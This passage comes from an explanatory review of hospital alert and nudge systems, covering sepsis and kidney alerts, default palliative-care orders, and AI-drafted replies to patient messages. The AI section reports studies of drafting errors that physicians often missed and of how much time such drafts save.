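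Most of its alerts are also still false. Over a whole hospital stay, staff would have to evaluate four to eight patients to find one with sepsis. To find one who would develop it within 12 hours, they would have to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts. The second figure is higher partly because the model keeps scoring the same patients, and an alert on Monday counts as false if the patient develops sepsis on Wednesday. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts but did not make them more accurate.

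Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the second version saves lives. Randomised trials of other sepsis alerts are more encouraging, at least about the speed of treatment. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a trial with 598 septic emergency patients, in which a flag in the record and an automatic message to a pharmacist cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. The median number of days patients spent alive and out of hospital over the next 28 days also rose, from 22.5 to 24.1. In a trial at a Thai hospital, an alert raised the share of patients who received antibiotics within an hour from 60% to 68%, although the median time fell by only four minutes.

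*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, which combined 18 studies, found that the risk of death was 19% lower with alerts. That would be a large benefit, but this is an association, and the alerts may not have caused the difference. Across these studies, 14% of patients died. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 19% reduction from that rate, a trial would need about 2,500 patients in each group, several times as many as in either of the randomised trials above. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reviewed 11 studies from emergency departments, only three of which measured what happened to care or patients after staff began to receive the alerts.

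### Why clinicians stop responding

People often use "alert fatigue" to explain why clinicians ignore alerts, but the term covers at least two possible causes. One is overload, when clinicians receive too much information to pick out what matters. The other is desensitisation, when they respond less to a particular alert the longer they have been seeing it. Hospitals should address overload by sending fewer useless alerts, but they might address desensitisation by changing how an old alert looks.

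*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested both explanations with the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. Each clinician typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year about recommended care, such as vaccinations and diabetes tests, and accepted about a fifth of them. They also received about 1,000 warnings a year about drug interactions and allergies, and accepted fewer than 1%.

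Clinicians' likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% for each additional reminder per patient visit, and by 10% for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference. Ancker and colleagues concluded that the cause was overload from complicated visits and uninformative reminders, rather than the amount of work itself.

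The 30% is a relative fall, so a clinician who accepted 20% of reminders would accept 14% after one more was added to each visit. At the median of 3.2 reminders per visit, the clinician would go from accepting 64 reminders per 100 visits to 59, so the extra reminder would lead to no extra action. Perhaps clinicians have time to act on only a certain number of reminders per visit, however many appear.

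The evidence against desensitisation is weaker, because Ancker and colleagues could follow only six newly introduced reminders. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one, a flu vaccination reminder, probably because many patients had already had the vaccine by late in the season. But the researchers also cite an earlier study by Embi and Leonard, in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

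Ancker and colleagues also compared different clinicians rather than randomly assigning some to receive more reminders. Clinicians who receive more reminders may have patients with more complicated illnesses, and so have good reasons to put off a routine test. Clinicians who received more drug warnings per visit accepted more reminders, which does not fit simple overload. The researchers suspected that some unmeasured difference between patients was responsible.

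Still, the finding about repeats is relevant to sepsis software that recalculates its score every 15 minutes. When clinicians dismissed a reminder the first time, they dismissed later repeats for the same patient 88% of the time. Clinicians will probably respond similarly to a sepsis alert that returns whenever someone opens the record, unless something about the patient has changed.

### Interruptions, lists and nurses

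A hospital can change how it delivers an alert without also preparing a response to it. The simplest choice is whether the alert interrupts people. Clinicians interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's record, because they had opened it for another reason. A list of high-risk patients avoids interrupting clinicians, but they may not look at it in time.

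A hospital could use the second Epic model for both a watchlist and interruptive alerts, adding patients to the list at a low score and interrupting doctors only at a much higher one. Wong and colleagues suggest that a flag could be useful for putting a patient on a watchlist, because between one in eight and one in four flagged patients will develop sepsis during their stay. It is harder to justify interrupting a doctor 21 to 35 times for each case that develops in the next 12 hours. These suggestions are based on the model's accuracy, not on an experiment in which staff received the same warnings both ways.

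Duke University Hospital instead changed who receives the alert. Its system, Sepsis Watch, estimates the chance that an emergency department patient will meet the criteria for sepsis within four hours. According to *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, the system bases the estimate on laboratory results, vital signs, medication and medical history, and updates it hourly on a web page that lists the patients. A dedicated nurse monitors the page and triages the patients before calling a physician.

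The workload seems manageable. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) reports a pilot in which an average of 14 patients a day met the criteria for sepsis and seven were at high risk. Even if these were all different people, the nurse would have less than one new patient an hour to consider. More of Duke's alerts are also likely to be right than at a hospital where sepsis is less common, because more than 20% of adults admitted through Duke's emergency department develop sepsis by its own definition.

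When a nurse checks sepsis alerts before calling physicians, the calls can be far more accurate than the original alerts. In an invented example, software sends 200 alerts, of which 30 are right. The nurse checks them all and passes on 27 of the true ones and 34 of the 170 false ones. Physicians then get 61 calls instead of 200 alerts, and 44% of the calls are right, compared with 15% of the alerts. However, this check misses three cases, adds some delay and requires paying the nurse's salary. A physician may also take a call more seriously than a pop-up, since the nurse can explain what seems wrong and answer questions.

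Another deployment sent sepsis alerts directly to emergency nurses. *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine* reports that after its introduction, in-hospital sepsis mortality fell by 1.9 percentage points and staff completed the recommended set of treatments more often. But this was a before-and-after study, so other changes at the hospital could have contributed. It also did not compare sending alerts to nurses with sending them to physicians.

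### Kidney alerts that changed little

Trials of alerts for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, show what can go wrong even when an alert reaches the right person. The benefit of an alert depends on a chain of conditions:

benefit per alert = p × u × a × b

Here p is the share of alerts that are right, u is the share of those patients whom staff are not already treating properly, a is the share of these whom staff treat because of the alert, and b is the average benefit of that treatment. In the 2021 test of the Epic model, p × u was 183 out of 6,971, or 2.6%. If staff had acted on 55% of the alerts, roughly the response rate at the hospital described in CAP Today, about one alert in 70 would have led to treatment that a patient needed and was not getting.

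*For Whom the Bell Tolls*, a review, describes the first randomised trial of kidney alerts, at the University of Pennsylvania. Wilson and colleagues assigned 1,201 patients to have alerts and 1,192 to usual care. With alerts, doctors did not call in kidney specialists more often or prescribe fewer drugs that can damage the kidneys. After seven days, the two groups did not differ on a combined measure of kidney function, dialysis and death.

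Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, had more success in changing what doctors did. Their trial of 2,208 patients at a Chinese hospital combined an alert with a set of recommended measures. Doctors diagnosed kidney injury more often and intervened more, but patients' kidney function and other outcomes did not improve.

Actions prompted by an alert can also make patients worse. Dialysis, which filters the blood by machine, can save lives, but it carries risks for someone who could have recovered without it. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 studies covering 41,837 patients. Alerts were associated with more dialysis and more visits from specialists, but not with fewer deaths. Kidney injuries were also less likely to get worse with alerts, and patients afterwards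 took fewer anti-inflammatory painkillers, which can harm the kidneys.

The average may also hide harm at particular hospitals. Wilson and colleagues tested a kidney alert at six US hospitals in a second randomised trial, published in 2021. *Impact of an Electronic Alert in Combination with a Care Bundle* reports that the results varied substantially between hospitals. A hospital therefore can't assume that an alert that helped elsewhere will be safe on its own wards. Preparing the orders in advance wouldn't solve this problem. It might raise a by making it easier to act, but where b is negative, that would harm more patients.

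## Predictions of death sent as reminders or as ready-made orders

Kidney alerts left doctors to decide on a response and carry it out. For patients who may be close to death, some hospitals use software that orders a consultation itself. Unlike a draft, the order goes ahead unless a doctor cancels it.

Researchers have run large randomised trials of these default orders and of reminders based on machine-learning predictions of death. None of the completed trials sent the same prediction in both forms, so comparing the forms also means comparing different hospitals, patients and actions.

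### A weekly list and a morning text

Oncologists correctly identify fewer than half of their patients who will die within six to twelve months. Most people with cancer die without a documented discussion of what they want from treatment. In *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians*, Manz, Parikh and colleagues (2020) tried to get clinicians at nine cancer clinics run by the University of Pennsylvania to hold more "serious illness conversations", which are structured discussions of a patient's outlook, priorities and goals.

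A machine-learning model used health records to estimate each patient's risk of dying within 180 days. Every Thursday, clinicians received an email showing how many conversations they had held in the past four weeks and how that compared with their peers. The email linked to a list of up to six patients with the highest predicted risk among those due in clinic the following week, leaving out anyone below 10%. On the morning of each appointment, the clinician also got a text reminder to consider a conversation, unless they had ticked a box to opt out or the patient had recently had one.

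The opt-out applied only to the reminder. If a clinician did nothing, the text arrived but no conversation took place, so the text was still an alert even though clinicians received it by default.

The trial had a stepped-wedge design, in which every group starts with usual care and switches to the intervention at a randomly chosen time. The researchers formed eight groups of clinics. None had the intervention for the first four weeks, and then two groups started it every four weeks until all had it. The trial ran from June to November 2019 and included 78 clinicians, 14,607 patients and 26,059 appointments. Most appointments with the intervention came later than those without it, so the researchers adjusted for time period as well as clinic.

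Clinicians documented conversations for 3.6% of appointments with high-risk patients before the switch (77 of 2,125) and 15.2% afterwards (304 of 1,999). The adjusted increase was 11.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.2 to 15.5). Among all patients, the share rose from 1.3% to 4.6%.

Manz and colleagues could not separate the effects of the feedback, the list and the texts. Peer comparison is probably not the main cause, because clinicians had already been receiving it by email for about a year. A later trial at the same university supports this. In *Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer*, Takvorian, Gabriel and colleagues (2024) sent all clinicians text reminders about high-risk patients and randomly added peer comparisons for some. Over six months, 11.2% of patients whose clinicians received only reminders had a documented conversation,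 compared with 11.5% of those whose clinicians also saw peer comparisons. Adding only a short patient questionnaire made no difference either, but adding both raised the share to 14.1%, which only just reached statistical significance.

Even then, more than 80% of high-risk patients had no documented conversation. Disbelief in the prediction may not be the main obstacle. *Using Electronic Health Record Mortality Data to Promote Goals-of-Care Discussions* (Mahendraker, Gutierrez-Asis and colleagues, 2024) describes a pilot at an Indiana hospital in which doctors were notified when a model predicted that a newly transferred patient might die within 30 days. The doctors agreed that all 42 patients were at risk, although they called the risk mild for 17. They planned a conversation or a palliative care consultation for only nine, compared with four of 42 earlier patients without the notice. A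 difference that small could easily be due to chance.

### Conversations increased more than care changed

*Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* (Manz, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extended the Pennsylvania study to 40 weeks and 20,506 patients. Clinicians documented conversations for 13.5% of appointments with high-risk patients after the switch, up from 3.4% before. Their response did not fade from alert fatigue, as often happens, perhaps because the weekly list was short.

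Most of the conversations after the switch, 752 of 1,262, were with patients the model had not flagged. Clinicians received no texts about these patients, but the emails counted conversations with all patients. Manz and colleagues also suggested that clinicians had become used to thinking about how long their patients might live. That habit would be useful because 44% of the patients who died during the study were not in the high-risk group.

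About 35% of high-risk patients died during the study, compared with 3% of the others. Most flagged patients therefore survived, but discussing their wishes with them could still be worthwhile.

Care at the end of life changed much less than the number of conversations did. Among patients who died, about 12% died in hospital both before and after the switch. About 60% enrolled in hospice, which provides comfort care for people expected to die soon, and the share who spent time in intensive care in their last month hardly changed. Only the use of cancer drugs in the last two weeks of life clearly fell, from 10.4% to 7.5%.

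That fall is hard to interpret, partly because its size depends heavily on the adjustment. The raw figures correspond to 30% lower odds of late drug treatment, while the adjusted estimate is 75% lower. Among the high-risk patients, whom the texts were about, the raw share fell only from 8.3% to 7.2%, and even the adjusted difference was not statistically significant.

### Consultations that go ahead unless cancelled

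*Default palliative care consultation for seriously ill hospitalized patients* (Courtright, Madden and colleagues, 2024) tested a stronger intervention at 11 US hospitals. The software requested consultations with palliative care specialists, which doctors normally have to do themselves. These specialists relieve the symptoms and stress of serious illness and help patients decide about treatment.

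This trial used clinical criteria, not a prediction of death, to select patients aged 65 or older with advanced lung disease, dementia or kidney failure. The criteria included being on dialysis or having had two hospital stays in the past year. Like the cancer trial, this one had a stepped-wedge design.

Courtright and her co-author Scott Halpern explained the procedure to Smith and his co-hosts on GeriPal, a podcast about geriatrics and palliative care. At 2 p.m. on the patient's second day in hospital, the software created the order and showed the doctor a message with the reason and a way to cancel. The order stayed inactive for 24 hours, then went to the palliative care team.

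The main analysis covered 24,065 patients who stayed at least 72 hours. With default orders, 43.9% had a consultation, compared with 16.6% in usual care. Consultations also came earlier, on average 3.4 days after admission instead of 4.6. But length of stay, the primary outcome, did not improve. The median was 0.5% shorter with default orders, and the confidence interval ran from 3.5% shorter to 2.5% longer. The researchers counted patients who died as having the longest stays, so that an early death would not look like a quick recovery.

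More than half of the patients with default orders never had a consultation, so consultations may still have shortened stays for some of those who did. Raeke (2024), in *A scalable strategy to increase inpatient palliative care*, reports that stays were an estimated 9.6% shorter among patients who saw a specialist only because of the default. A rough calculation gives about 2%, assuming that the overall reduction of 0.5% came entirely from the extra 27% of patients who had consultations. The larger estimate therefore depends on the statistical method and is weak evidence for a benefit.

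Default referrals have also worked outside hospital. In *Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer*, Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 15 clinics in Tennessee to usual care or default referrals for patients with advanced lung or digestive cancers. An algorithm scored the patients using national guidelines, not machine learning, and research staff checked the records and removed incorrect flags. The oncologist received a message explaining the referral and had 48 hours to opt out by giving a reason. If the oncologist did not opt out, a nurse phoned the patient to offer a visit. Oncologists let 265 of 296 referrals stand, 166 patients agreed to a visit and 130 completed one.

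| | Cancer reminders | Default hospital consultations | Default cancer referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for selecting patients | Machine-learning prediction | Clinical criteria | Guideline-based score |
| If the doctor does nothing | No conversation | Request goes ahead after 24 hours | Nurse phones the patient after 48 hours |
| Action in usual care | 3.6% of appointments | 16.6% of patients | 8.3% of patients |
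| Action with the intervention | 15.2% of appointments | 43.9% of patients | 43.9% of patients |

The default orders led to action for a much larger share of patients, but acting on a reminder is harder. A doctor who gets a text must find the time and words to talk about death, while one who leaves a default order in place passes that task to someone else. The reminders produced the larger relative increase, quadrupling the rate of conversations, while the hospital default multiplied consultations by 2.6.

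*Enhancing goals of care discussions* (Poco, Shah and Malhotra, 2026) combined trials and weaker studies of prompts to clinicians and found no significant difference between types of prompt. This result provides little evidence about defaults, because only one of the 51 reviewed studies used a default alone.

### Why defaults change what doctors do

A default order can change a doctor's behaviour in three ways. It saves effort, because the doctor no longer has to place the order. The doctor may also take it as a recommendation, assuming that the hospital would not have ordered the consultation without good reason. And people tend to leave things as they are, even when changing them would be easy.

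The hospital trial offers some evidence about effort. Halpern told Smith that cancelling an order was no harder than placing one in usual care. Let v be the value that a doctor sees in a consultation, which is negative if the doctor is against it, and let c be the effort of either placing or cancelling the order. If only effort matters, the consultation goes ahead

- when v > c, if the doctor has to order it;
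- when v > −c, if the doctor has to cancel it.

The default then matters only when v is between −c and c, meaning that the doctor doesn't care enough either way to make the effort. In usual care, about 17% of patients had consultations, whereas doctors let about 90% of the default orders stand. The default therefore seems to have changed whether a consultation was ordered for about 73 patients in every 100, or somewhat fewer if some orders in usual care never led to a consultation. If c is only a few clicks, doctors would have to be almost indifferent about nearly three-quarters of these patients, so saved clicks are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Effort could matter more if c includes the work of reading the record and deciding.

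The trial can't show whether doctors agreed that a consultation was needed or just went along with it. The message gave a clinical reason for the consultation, which may have persuaded some doctors, but others may never have considered it. The message was also a reminder, so some doctors might have ordered the consultation after a plain alert.

In the Tennessee trial, both groups of doctors received reports comparing their referral rates with those of their peers, so peer comparison can't explain the difference. But the default combined all three possible causes. The nurse took over introducing palliative care to the patient, the message included an argument for the referral, and the referral went ahead if the doctor didn't respond. Having to give a reason may also have discouraged doctors from opting out.

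A trial could separate these causes by giving some doctors an alert, some a pre-filled order to sign, and some an order that goes ahead unless they cancel it. All three groups would get the same explanation. If the pre-filled order led to more consultations than the alert, that would point mainly to saved effort. If the automatic order led to still more, that would point to inertia. To measure the effect of endorsement, the researchers could keep the order the same and vary how strongly the message recommends it.

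### Trials that add a prediction

Courtright and colleagues had earlier combined a machine-learning prediction with a default order in a small, non-randomised pilot, described in *Electronic health record mortality prediction model for targeted palliative care*. The pilot compared eight weeks of usual care (138 admissions) with eight weeks (134 admissions) in which patients with at least a 30% predicted risk of dying within six months got a palliative care consultation unless a doctor opted out. Consultations rose by 74% and took place a day and a half sooner, according to Health Data Management's *EHR mortality prediction model boosts palliative care consults*.

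The full trial of this system, at six Pennsylvania hospitals, replaced the default with a forced choice. According to the trial record on Syfrah (2022), doctors must choose to provide palliative care themselves, call in specialists or defer the matter. If they choose specialists, a second prompt helps them place the order quickly. Because doctors have to pick an option, the outcome can't be decided by inertia. But the trial compares the forced choice with usual care, not with a default order. It was due to finish in May 2026, with a target of 18,884 patients.

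An even larger trial comes closer to comparing an alert with a default order. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Comparing Optimized Models of Primary And Specialist Services for Palliative Care (COMPASS-PC)* describes a plan for 48 hospitals and about 78,000 patients with at least a 70% predicted risk of dying within a year. In one group of hospitals, an alert will ask doctors to record whether they have addressed the patient's palliative care needs. In another, the software will order a specialist consultation by default. The third will provide usual care. In all three groups, patients with a predicted risk of 95% or more will get the default order.

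Tundra Space's *Comparing Optimized Models of Primary And Specialist Services for Palliative Care* lists the trial as enrolling by invitation. The comparison will be valuable, but it won't isolate the effect of form, because doctors in the alert group will receive training and provide the care themselves, while the default brings in specialists. If patients do better with the default, the reason could be the specialists' skill.

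### What happened to unsuitable orders

Doctors in both default trials cancelled about one order in ten. In Tennessee, their most common reason was that the patient was not ill enough to need a referral, followed by practical barriers and a feeling that it was too early. Patients whose orders were cancelled did not differ meaningfully from the rest in their recorded characteristics. The doctors may have known things that were not in the record, or they may have been inconsistent.

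Some of the 90% of orders that were not cancelled may also have been unsuitable. In the hospital trial, 45% of patients with default orders, or roughly 4,600 people, neither had their order cancelled nor saw a specialist. Some went home or died first. Palliative care teams also chose whom to see. They had always done some triage, but the default orders gave them many more requests, and most teams had no lasting increase in staff. Courtright told Smith that the researchers did not systematically record how the teams chose, so it is unclear how many of these patients did not need a consultation and how many missed one that would have helped.

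A prediction would not remove this work. *Building a presence*, a 2026 study of six US health systems, found that algorithms for identifying palliative care patients flagged many whom staff found unsuitable after reviewing their records. Other flagged patients declined the service. In Tennessee, more than a third of the patients whose oncologists had let the referral stand also declined.

It is harder to say whether the extra consultations led to better decisions. With default orders, the odds of discharge to hospice rose by 30% and the odds of having a do-not-resuscitate order rose by 40%, while deaths in hospital stayed about the same. Halpern thinks this pattern suggests, but does not prove, that care better fit patients' wishes. In Tennessee, 6.5% of patients who died had cancer drugs in their last two weeks, compared with 16.1% in usual care. Quality of life did not improve, although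 only 78 patients completed the survey at 24 weeks.

Not every patient wants less treatment near death, either. When Takvorian and colleagues surveyed high-risk cancer patients, 62% of those who answered were willing to go through "everything" for a chance of living longer. None of these trials compared each patient's wishes with the care they received, so we can't tell from them whether patients got the care they wanted.

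The choice between opt-in and opt-out approval matters most for messages that nobody considers. In an invented example, a hospital's software proposes 100 consultations, of which 60 are suitable. Doctors consider only half of the suitable proposals and half of the unsuitable ones, but judge those correctly. If doctors have to approve each order, 30 suitable consultations go ahead and 30 do not. If orders go ahead unless doctors cancel them, all 60 suitable consultations go ahead, but so do 20 of the 40 unsuitable ones. Opt-out approval is better if missing a suitable consultation is more than two-thirds as bad as holding an unsuitable one.

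That threshold would be the same whether doctors considered 10% or 90% of the proposals, provided the ones they skipped were just as suitable as the rest. The share they consider affects how many patients get the default, but not which default is better. If the doctor doesn't cancel an unsuitable order for a palliative care consultation, the specialist or the patient can still stop it. An automatic drug order may have no such checks before the first dose.

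## AI-drafted replies to patients

Patients read whatever written reply the doctor sends and may act on it, whereas an unsuitable palliative care order has to get past a specialist before it affects the patient. By 2025, more than 100 health systems were using AI to help clinicians with these messages, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*.

Patients ask about symptoms, medicines, test results or paperwork through a portal, a secure website linked to their health record. In the drafting tool built into Epic's records software, one language model (an AI system that produces text) sorts each message into a category, and another drafts a reply from the message and parts of the patient's record. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) reports that the draft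 usually appears within a minute. The doctor can click "Start with Draft" and edit it, or click "Start Blank Reply". The draft reaches the patient only if the doctor sends it. At the University of California San Diego, where the study took place, the drafts ended with a line saying that the named doctor had "reviewed and edited" the message, although the doctor had not yet changed anything when the draft appeared.

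Some of these messages describe emergencies that the patient may not recognise. Software could respond with an alert that says "possible emergency" and leave the rest to the clinic. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists several systems that sort messages by urgency in this way. A kind, fluent draft that recommends rest and fluids can instead make a possible emergency look routine to the doctor.

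Some of the studies below compare drafts with a blank page, and others look at drafts alone. None gave doctors an alert and a draft for the same message.

### Four planted errors

Biro and colleagues tested whether doctors notice when a draft is wrong. In their simulation, published in npj Digital Medicine in 2025, 20 primary care physicians reviewed and edited drafted replies to 18 patient messages before sending them. Four of the drafts contained errors. One misspelled the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination. The third missed signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth answered a message about a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, with general information about stomach viruses.

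Between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians failed to correct each error, according to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service. Fifteen failed to correct the ketoacidosis draft. Only one physician corrected all four drafts, and on average they missed about two-thirds of the errors.

Medical Economics reports that 35% to 45% of the physicians, or seven to nine people, sent the faulty drafts without any edits. Since at least 13 missed each error, at least four physicians must have edited each draft without correcting the error. A hospital that counts edits as evidence of review would therefore overestimate how many errors doctors catch.

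Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the drafts and 75% said the drafts were safe to use. At least 14 of the 15 who called them safe had just sent a patient a reply containing an error. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound, which is a form of automation bias. They also suggest that a plausible answer can stop a doctor from looking for another diagnosis. That would fit the ketoacidosis case, where the draft's explanation was a common illness with similar symptoms.

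The figures are rough because the study had only 20 participants. If 13 of 20 miss an error, the true rate among similar physicians could be from about 43% to 82%. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, which summarizes the study, also describes no group that worked without drafts. This matters most for the two emergencies, because doctors miss those unaided too. A hurried physician writing without a draft might also have told the child's parents about stomach viruses. The experiment measured how many errors in drafts get past doctors, but it can't show how many errors drafts add.

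### Time spent on each reply

Studies in working clinics have mostly measured clinicians' effort. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports an early five-week pilot with 162 clinicians at Stanford in the summer of 2023. When a draft was available, clinicians started from it 20% of the time on average. In primary care, pharmacists did so 44% of the time, but physicians and advanced practitioners did so only 15% of the time. The average time per reply stayed at a little over four minutes.

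When clinicians use few of the drafts, any time saved is hard to detect. If they start from one draft in five and save 30 seconds each time, the average reply takes six seconds less. The change in reply time varied so much between clinicians that the Stanford pilot could not have reliably detected a difference that small.

Tai-Seale and colleagues used a stronger design. They randomly gave 52 volunteers access to drafts either immediately or three weeks later, and compared them with 70 colleagues who had no access. Access to drafts led doctors to spend 22% more time reading before they began a reply. Writing time fell by 6%, which could easily be due to chance, and replies became 18% longer. At the volunteers' usual pace, that is about six more seconds of reading and four fewer of writing.

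Doctors at a Dutch university hospital used drafts more often. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025) studied 919 replies by 100 physicians, who started from the draft in 58% of cases. But only a quarter of all replies kept more than about a tenth of the draft's wording.

| | Blank page | Draft, nearly all discarded | Draft, more than a tenth kept |
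|---|---|---|---|
| Replies | 390 | 302 | 227 |
| Time before starting the reply | 34 seconds | 54 seconds | 53 seconds |
| Time writing | 88 seconds | 100 seconds | 74 seconds |
| Total time | 157 seconds | 171 seconds | 153 seconds |
| Length of reply | 34 words | 37 words | 54 words |

(The times and lengths are medians, so the two stages do not add up to the total.)

Doctors who kept a good part of the draft wrote faster but spent longer reading, and the four-second difference in total time was not statistically significant. Replies took longest when the doctor started from a draft and then deleted most of it. However, the doctors chose when to use a draft, so the questions may have been harder in some groups than in others.

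Reviews of the wider literature found similar results. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covered 23 studies and found low use and no strong evidence that drafts save time. In every study that compared length, the AI's replies were longer than those people wrote. A year later, Guo and colleagues found 35 studies and described the time savings as inconsistent.

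A large New York University study produced one of the more favourable results. It covered more than 55,000 messages between October 2023 and August 2024, according to NYU's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that clinicians responded about 20 seconds faster with a draft, a saving of 7%, but that reviewing and editing drafts might offset this gain.

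### Less burden in the same time

Clinicians often say that drafts make their work easier, even when they spend just as much time on it. In the Stanford pilot, their average score for mental workload fell from 61 to 47 on a scale of 0 to 100, and their score for work exhaustion also fell. In another pilot that Hu and colleagues review, 72% of the clinicians surveyed thought drafts could reduce their mental load, but only 41% thought drafts could reduce their time in the inbox.

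Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues suggest that a draft may make it easier to start a reply. Correcting a sentence is less demanding than composing one, even if both take half a minute. Drafts also supply warmth that a tired doctor may struggle to produce. One physician in San Diego liked the "empathic tone" of the drafts and said it felt better to send them, though others found them too nice.

Doctors may also use some of the time saved to write longer replies. The Dutch doctors who started from a blank page took about 2.6 seconds per word. At that pace, a 54-word reply would take 140 seconds to write instead of 74. Patients were not asked whether they needed the extra 20 words.

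The Stanford figures probably overstate the relief. Only 73 of the 162 clinicians completed both surveys, and the study had no comparison group. Their workload score fell by almost a quarter, although they used drafts for only a fifth of replies. Something else, such as enthusiasm for a new tool or a quieter summer, may have contributed.

Work can also feel easier because people do less of it. In the simulation by Biro and colleagues, 80% of the physicians said the drafts reduced their mental workload, and nearly all let at least one error through. The chess players who stopped calculating when software gave them the move would presumably have reported less effort too. If a hospital measures only how tired its doctors feel, it can't tell whether drafts have reduced the time they spend typing or how much they think about their replies.

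### When editing costs more than writing

A doctor has to read a draft before knowing whether it is any good. Let R be the extra time needed to read and check a draft, q the share of drafts that turn out to be usable, and S the writing time that a usable draft saves. Reading every draft saves time overall only when

q × S > R.

If each draft takes 20 seconds to check and a usable draft saves a minute, more than a third of the drafts have to be usable to save time overall. In the Dutch hospital, checking a draft took about 19 seconds and a usable draft saved about 14, so drafts would not have saved time overall even if all of them had been usable. This calculation does not include any benefit from the longer replies, which some patients may have valued.

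In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) estimated how much editing drafts would need, using 146,000 conversations between patients and clinicians at a large US hospital. They used about 144,000 of these to train models and took test messages from the rest. They had clinicians reply to the test messages, generated drafts for the same messages, and used another model to find which parts of each draft matched the clinician's reply. The clinician would have to add anything the draft lacked and delete anything that did not match.

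Suppose a clinician would write four sentences, and a draft has ten, two of which match. The draft contains half of what the clinician wants, but 80% of it has to be deleted. To use it, the clinician would have to read all ten sentences, decide which eight to delete (which takes longer than deleting them), and write the missing two. Without the draft, the clinician would write four sentences.

The best commercial model in the study by Seegmiller and colleagues was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. With a prompt describing what clinicians' replies usually contain, it produced drafts that included 43% of the clinician's reply, but only 20% of the drafts' content matched that reply. Seegmiller and colleagues combine the two figures into a single score and estimate that such drafts would reduce editing by about 26%. They did not measure how long editing takes.

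In Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, says that editing 75% of a draft may take a physician more time and energy than writing from scratch. He guesses that the share has to fall below 30% before drafts help substantially. Both figures are his estimates, not study results. Physicians he works with say that drafts save about a quarter of their time on shorter messages, where there is less to check.

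The matching score probably overstates how much doctors would edit. When Seegmiller and colleagues treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another, the reply scored only 24%, slightly below Gemini. Two competent clinicians can answer the same message quite differently, and both answers can be fine. A doctor who receives an acceptable draft will often send it, even if it is not what they would have written. That saves time, but the draft then determines much of what the patient reads.

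### What drafts change in the reply

In a simulation published in 2024, researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, compared the replies doctors write with and without a draft. They used OpenAI's GPT-4 to generate 100 fictional cancer patients and a question from each. Six radiation oncologists wrote their own answers to questions, and later edited replies by GPT-4 without being told who or what had written them.

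The edited replies were closer in length and content to GPT-4's drafts than to the replies doctors wrote on their own. The doctors often kept the drafts' explanations of the illness and its treatment, which their own shorter replies tended to leave out. These explanations may well help patients, but GPT-4's drafts also gave fewer direct instructions than the doctors did, and patients with dangerous symptoms need those more than explanations.

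The doctors judged 58% of the drafts acceptable to send without editing. They thought 7.1% could put the patient at risk if sent unedited, and 0.6% could lead to death. The usual problem was that the draft did not convey how urgently the patient needed to seek care. If doctors missed two-thirds of such problems, as Biro's physicians did with the planted errors, about five in every 100 drafts would still pose a risk when they reached patients. This is only a rough estimate, because the two simulations used different patients, doctors and kinds of error.

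Doctors sometimes overrule a draft on the point that matters most. In one example from Tai-Seale and colleagues, the draft reply to a patient with a painful elbow mentioned a possible X-ray or physical therapy. The physician kept the opening sentence about the patient's knee and rewrote the rest, explaining that an X-ray was unlikely to show much and that an examination should come first. In another, the physician kept the friendly remarks about a holiday but raised a concern about the dose of a medicine.

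A doctor reviewing a draft can correct bad advice more easily than notice a missing question. Dartmouth describes a 32-year-old woman who took medicine for acid reflux and wrote that she was constantly nauseous. The draft suggested she might need to adjust her diet, while a physician asked whether she could be pregnant. Nothing in the draft was obviously false, so a doctor checking it line by line could have approved it.

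Such omissions were common in the drafts that Seegmiller and colleagues tested. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, but small language models without special training or prompting did so in only 2% of drafts. These models offered a medical assessment in 89% of drafts, compared with 34% of the clinicians' replies. After training designed around the contents of good replies, the models asked about symptoms in 29% of drafts. Larger models may ask more questions even without such training.

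*Retrospective Comparative Analysis of Prostate Cancer In-Basket Messages* (2024), a study of a model built for radiation oncology, describes the doctor's role as changing from "Experts" to "Judges". A doctor judging a single finished draft has to work out what is missing from it.

### Better drafts and marked errors

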